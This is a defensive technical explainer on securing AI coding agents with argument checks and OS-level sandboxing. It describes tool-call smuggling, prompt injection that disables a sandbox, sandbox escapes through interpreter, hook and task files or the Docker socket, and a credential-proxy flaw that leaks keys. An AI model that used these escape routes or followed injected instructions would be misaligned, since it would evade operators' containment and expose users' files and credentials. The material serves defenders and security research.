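A correct prompt isn't enough if the check and the executor interpret the call separately. An attacker can exploit differences between their parsers so that the check approves one call and the executor runs another, which Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) call tool-call smuggling in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*. They propose parsing each call once, including any structured text inside an argument, and dropping every field that the approved schema doesn't list. The check examines the resulting object, and the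 executor receives that same object instead of the original text. If the object crosses a network, the sender seals it together with the call's identifier so that nobody can alter or swap it on the way.

The remedy stopped all 7,412 inputs the two researchers had crafted and every complete attack they had built. Less thorough measures failed against an attacker who knew about them. These included strict validation, comparing two parsers' results, and checking the parsed call but then forwarding the original text.

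Passing on the same object keeps the arguments unchanged, but their effect may still depend on what happened earlier. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), an agent in Cursor before version 2.3 could change the shell's settings without approval and so alter what a trusted command did when it ran later. A payment is easier to approve reliably, because the amount and the recipient largely determine what happens. An approval of `run_tests` would also have to cover the test files, which the agent may have just edited.

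## Isolating the agent with the operating system

Any code that `run_tests` launches has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. An operator can set limits on these operations, and the kernel then refuses any forbidden request, regardless of the tool argument that caused it.

### The case for isolation

Suppose the operator starts the notes tools in a process that may read only `/work/notes` and the system's program files. The one-line `read_note` still accepts any path. When the model supplies the payroll path, the executor passes it on, the kernel refuses to open the file, and the tool returns an error. The kernel also blocks attempts to reach the file through `..`, an absolute path or a symbolic link, because it applies the limit to the file the path resolves to. The limit also covers a Python program that builds the path while it runs.

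The operator didn't have to foresee any of these. An argument check works only if its author understood how another program would treat each value, but the operator can write an isolation rule knowing only what the task requires. For reading notes, that is access to one directory.

Isolation can also reduce approval prompts, since a command that can't affect anything outside the workspace needs less supervision. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

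In 2026, Willison discussed a case in which Claude Code's auto mode let a malicious program start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it. Willison and the researcher who reported the case agree that anyone whose agent might attract an attacker should run it in a sandbox. They also advise restricting outgoing connections, monitoring the agent, and keeping home directories and login keys out of its reach.

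### How the limits work

An isolation policy for the notes agent might look like this:

```
may read:         /work/notes and the system's program files
may write:        /work/drafts
may start:        the search program
may connect to:   nothing
```

On Linux, a kernel feature called Landlock can enforce the first three lines. A launcher program opens the permitted directories, specifies what a process may do in each, applies those limits to itself, and then starts the tool. The tool and every program it starts inherit the limits, and none of them can remove the limits. The launcher doesn't need administrator rights. It should close any forbidden files it has open before starting the tool, because Landlock checks access when a process opens a file, not on each read.

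Seccomp, another Linux feature, limits the kinds of requests a process can make to the kernel. It can stop a tool from opening network connections or mounting a disk. It can't by itself allow access to the notes while blocking the payroll file, because a seccomp filter receives a file path only as a memory address and can't read the text stored there. Sandboxes therefore often use seccomp together with Landlock.

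The equivalent on macOS is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of rules to a process and its children. A profile can deny or allow everything by default and list the exceptions. If it allows everything by default, any operation its author forgot to list is still allowed.

The payroll directory doesn't exist inside a container unless the operator shares it. The same is true inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that, unlike a container, has its own kernel.

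Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, uses microVMs. According to @IT, an agent inside one can run any command, even as administrator, without an allowlist. A proxy on the host checks web traffic against the operator's rules, and other TCP connections need a rule that names the address and port. An attack on the agent can still succeed inside the microVM, but code that looks for the user's login key files won't find them there, and any change it makes to the sandbox's startup files disappears when the user deletes the sandbox.

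Stronger isolation usually adds more overhead. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* lists start-up delays, memory use and session limits as drawbacks of microVMs. Restrictions that the local kernel enforces avoid these drawbacks, but Pillar Security considers such restrictions unsuitable for platforms that serve many customers.

Operators should also test a sandbox before relying on it, because a policy may allow more than its author intended. ControlPlane's *Announcing the Sandbox Probe* describes a program that runs inside a sandbox, tries to reach resources on the machine, and reports which ones it could access.

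### What NVIDIA requires

NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents treats three controls as mandatory:

| Control | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known destinations | Sending out source code or passwords, and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Changing files that run when a terminal opens, redirecting data through altered settings, and replacing ordinary programs with malicious ones |
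| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those in the workspace | Adding commands that run outside the sandbox, and planting instructions that influence later sessions |

The network control should also cover DNS, the system that finds the address for a domain name, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the names a program looks up. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers.

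A user may approve an unlisted connection or a write outside the workspace, unless company policy forbids it. But only a person editing configuration files directly should be able to change them, because these files may specify hooks or commands that start MCP servers, and both often run outside the sandbox. A hook is a command that runs automatically at certain moments, and a malicious one in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

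Blocking reads outside the workspace is only a recommendation. That makes some sense for a coding agent, which often needs to read libraries and system settings. Leaving this control out would be a mistake for the notes agent, because reading the payroll file is itself the harm. The agent could include the salaries in its answer to an unauthorised user without writing a file or opening a connection.

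NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts, and deleting old sandboxes before code and passwords build up in them. A person should approve each exception separately rather than give one approval that covers many later actions.

### Limits that change with each call

An ordinary sandbox has a fixed policy, but the right policy can depend on what the user has just asked for. Publishing a project on GitHub is normal until the project contains a private key. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, propose a design that gives each call its own limits:

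1. A program analyses the tool's source code and lists its effects, such as writing files or sending data. The team calls this list a synopsis.
2. The developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that takes a policy as an extra argument.
3. The program analyses the code again to check that every effect has a sandbox and that the code can't alter the policy.
4. When the model requests a call, the agent's software compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It refuses the call or sends it on with limits for that call.
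5. The small sandbox checks the actual path or network address just before the effect happens.

In the team's example, the policy for editing files amounts to this:

```
normally:                           may send data, may not write files
if the user asked for an edit:      may write in ~/workspace
if sensitive data is present:       may not send data
```

Most of these small sandboxes are wrappers around ordinary library functions, so the kernel doesn't enforce them. The analysis therefore has to confirm that the developer used them everywhere. Programs that the tool starts are restricted more tightly. Their file changes stay temporary until a final check, and their network traffic goes through a proxy.

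The team tested the design on three tasks: saving a key to a settings file, editing private code and publishing a project. Each task had a version with only wanted effects and one with an unwanted effect. The team recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed, of 3 | Unwanted versions blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
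| None | 3 | 0 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to the shell's startup file. It also let a tool send undisclosed usage data and let the agent publish a private key, because its policy allowed network access. Blocking the network would have stopped both, but it would also have stopped the user from publishing a harmless project.

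Adam and colleagues measured which actions each protection allowed, but not how much it slowed execution. Developers would have to change their tools to use the design, and a remote server would have to prove that it runs the analysed code. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and the team expects more false refusals in Python and JavaScript. They also supplied the right policy for each call, which a real system would have to work out. The experiment covered three tasks, which is enough to show that the idea can work but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

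### When the model can turn the sandbox off

OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent whose shell tool could run commands in a sandbox, but the tool's schema included an argument that disabled the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) explains that the model could set this argument in any call and that the default settings allowed it. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent run any command directly on the user's machine, even though the project classed the model as untrusted in its threat model.

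INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 under version 4 of the severity scale. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), noted on 2 June that a demonstration of the attack existed. Version 0.5.1 fixes the flaw, so anyone using an earlier version should update.

Such a switch can be useful because some legitimate commands need a device or directory that the sandbox blocks. It should be in a settings file that the agent can't edit, and it shouldn't appear in the schema. If the model needs an exception, the software can ask the user to approve that one command. The user's answer should reach the executor separately from the model's arguments, so that the model can't approve the command itself.

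### Files that a program outside later trusts

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still affect the host by writing a file that another program later uses. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published for Pillar Security on 20 July, reports seven findings about coding agents. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent.

| Product | How the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
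|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules protected Git's usual directory name, but Git can use others | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook file in the workspace could run commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
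| Antigravity | Its Seatbelt profile allowed everything it didn't list | Accepted as valid but downgraded |
| Codex | It approved a Git command by name without considering its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's background service | Fixed by Cursor, but the other two teams didn't treat it as a vulnerability |

In the first four findings, the agent wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later trusted. In the Python case, the agent changed the interpreter stored in the project's folder, which it was allowed to do. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then searched the project for interpreters and started the one it found. The changed interpreter ran with the user's rights, although the agent's own process never left the sandbox.

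Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. That makes an attack harder, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories to see what they contain. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors issued patches, while Pillar's posts record fixes only from Cursor and OpenAI.

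Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any project file that can start a program as sensitive, and asking for approval before an agent creates or changes one. They also recommend that programs that use the agent's files run under the same limits as the agent. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that monitors how other programs use an agent's files, but the vendors' fixes confirm several of the findings.

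Protecting a list of configuration files, as NVIDIA requires, would block some of these attacks. But such a list can fail, as it did in the Git directory finding, where the sandbox protected one name and Git accepted another. NVIDIA's recommendation to put the whole editor in the sandbox would protect more, because if the Python extension had run under the agent's limits, the changed interpreter would have had no extra access.

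Another fix is to give the agent a separate copy of the project, which Docker Sandboxes does with its `--clone` option. By default, the agent works on the host's own files, so it can change build scripts and Git hooks that the user may later run. @IT adds that changed hooks don't appear in `git diff`. With a separate copy, Git doesn't transfer hooks along with commits, but it does transfer build scripts, so someone still has to review those scripts before running them on the host.

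A similar problem can arise between sandboxes. By default, Docker Sandboxes lets agents share one store of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. An agent that changes a skill in one sandbox can influence any agent that loads that skill in another. Users can turn off the sharing when they create a sandbox.

### Services that act on the agent's behalf

A sandbox limits the agent's process but not services running outside it. If the agent can send requests to a service with greater rights, that service may perform actions that the kernel would block if the agent tried them directly.

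*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated this with Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers on developers' computers. Its background service can share the user's files with a container. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used Seatbelt profiles that denied everything by default, but their agents could reach the service when network access was switched on. An agent could then tell the service to start a container with read and write access to the user's whole home directory.

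Lisichkin sent almost the same report to all three teams. Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that it hadn't intended this behaviour and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the problem depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI said its current permissions block connections to such services unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

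OpenAI has a point about the configuration, since the attack didn't work with network access off. But someone who turns it on so an agent can download a library hasn't necessarily agreed to share their home directory. A warning in the documentation helps only users who read it and realise that network access could include access to a local service.

The immediate fix is to block the agent's access to the service's socket, the local connection point where programs send it requests. For the longer term, Lisichkin recommends stronger containment, such as real containers or gVisor, which handles a program's system calls before they reach the host's kernel. A container won't help if the operator shares Docker's socket with it, which people sometimes do so that an agent can build its own containers. An agent that builds containers needs a separate Docker service inside its microVM.

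Operators sometimes deliberately let a sandboxed agent use the host's credentials. For example, Docker Sandboxes lets an AI agent use the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and proves the user's identity to other machines. @IT explains that code in the sandbox can't copy the keys but can log in with them while the sandbox is running. A network rule that permits only the code-hosting site limits these logins to that site, but the code can still do whatever the key allows there.

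### Keys that leave an intact sandbox

An agent often needs a key to use an online service. If the key is inside the sandbox, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to read it. *Security Advisory* (2026) from Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, describes a case from April. A process inside the sandbox held a customer's key in memory, and Daytona's standard setup let anyone who could run commands there become administrator without a password, read the key and impersonate the customer. Daytona fixed the problem on the day a researcher reported it.

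Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that Docker Sandboxes keeps the real key outside the sandbox and puts only a placeholder inside. When the agent contacts a service, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends this kind of secret injection.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a flaw in that design. It involves kits, which are packaged configurations for agents that third parties can write. An attack would have gone as follows:

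1. A developer approved a kit's use of a key for a service such as GitHub. Docker recorded the approved destination.
2. The kit's author released an update that changed the destination to a server under the author's control.
3. The developer started the updated kit. The proxy checked that the developer had approved the service but didn't compare the new destination with the recorded one.
4. The proxy sent the real key to the attacker's server.

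The developer received no new prompt. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked normal afterwards.

The flaw affected 13 services in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which fixed it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) rates its severity 5.6 out of 10. The score is moderate because the developer must already have approved the service and then start the altered kit. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key for Anthropic's service and that the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks.

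Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* adds that the new version treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. Users should update, review the kits they have approved, and replace any key that may have leaked. Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a leak, since a thief can do much less with a key that can only read one repository than with one that can change them all.

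The attack came from a changed configuration and involved no bad tool argument or escape from the microVM. Isolating the code didn't protect the key because the proxy that held it was outside the microVM and accepted a destination chosen by the kit.

### Why tools still need to check their arguments

Argument checks are still necessary with isolation, because the kernel has no information about which of an agent's permitted actions the user wants. Suppose the notes agent's MCP server gains a second tool, `read_payslip`, for staff who may see their own pay. Both tools run in one process, so the operator has to let that process open the payroll directory. If `read_note` tries to open the payroll file, the kernel allows it, and only a path check in `read_note` can prevent this.

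The operator could run each tool in a separate process with its own limits. This works well for directories but less well for a database of shopping baskets, because the kernel can control the connection to the database but not which customer's basket a call opens.

A sandbox on the user's computer also can't control what a remote MCP server does, except by blocking the connection. Once connected, the server can do anything its operator allows. Network rules can be too coarse. Adam and colleagues note that reading a social media post and publishing one may use the same domain, so a rule that lists domains can't allow one and block the other.

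An agent can also do serious damage within its workspace. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, studied 13 agent frameworks and found that agents have too little information about, and control over, how their actions affect files. A sandbox confines a mistaken deletion to the workspace, but that may be where the user keeps the only copy of their work. A backup that the agent can't reach would let the user restore lost files.

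Isolation has to be the main protection when the tool is a shell or a Python interpreter. A narrow tool such as `read_note` should still check the paths it receives, because its process may be able to open files other than notes. The sandbox is then a second barrier if the check has a flaw.
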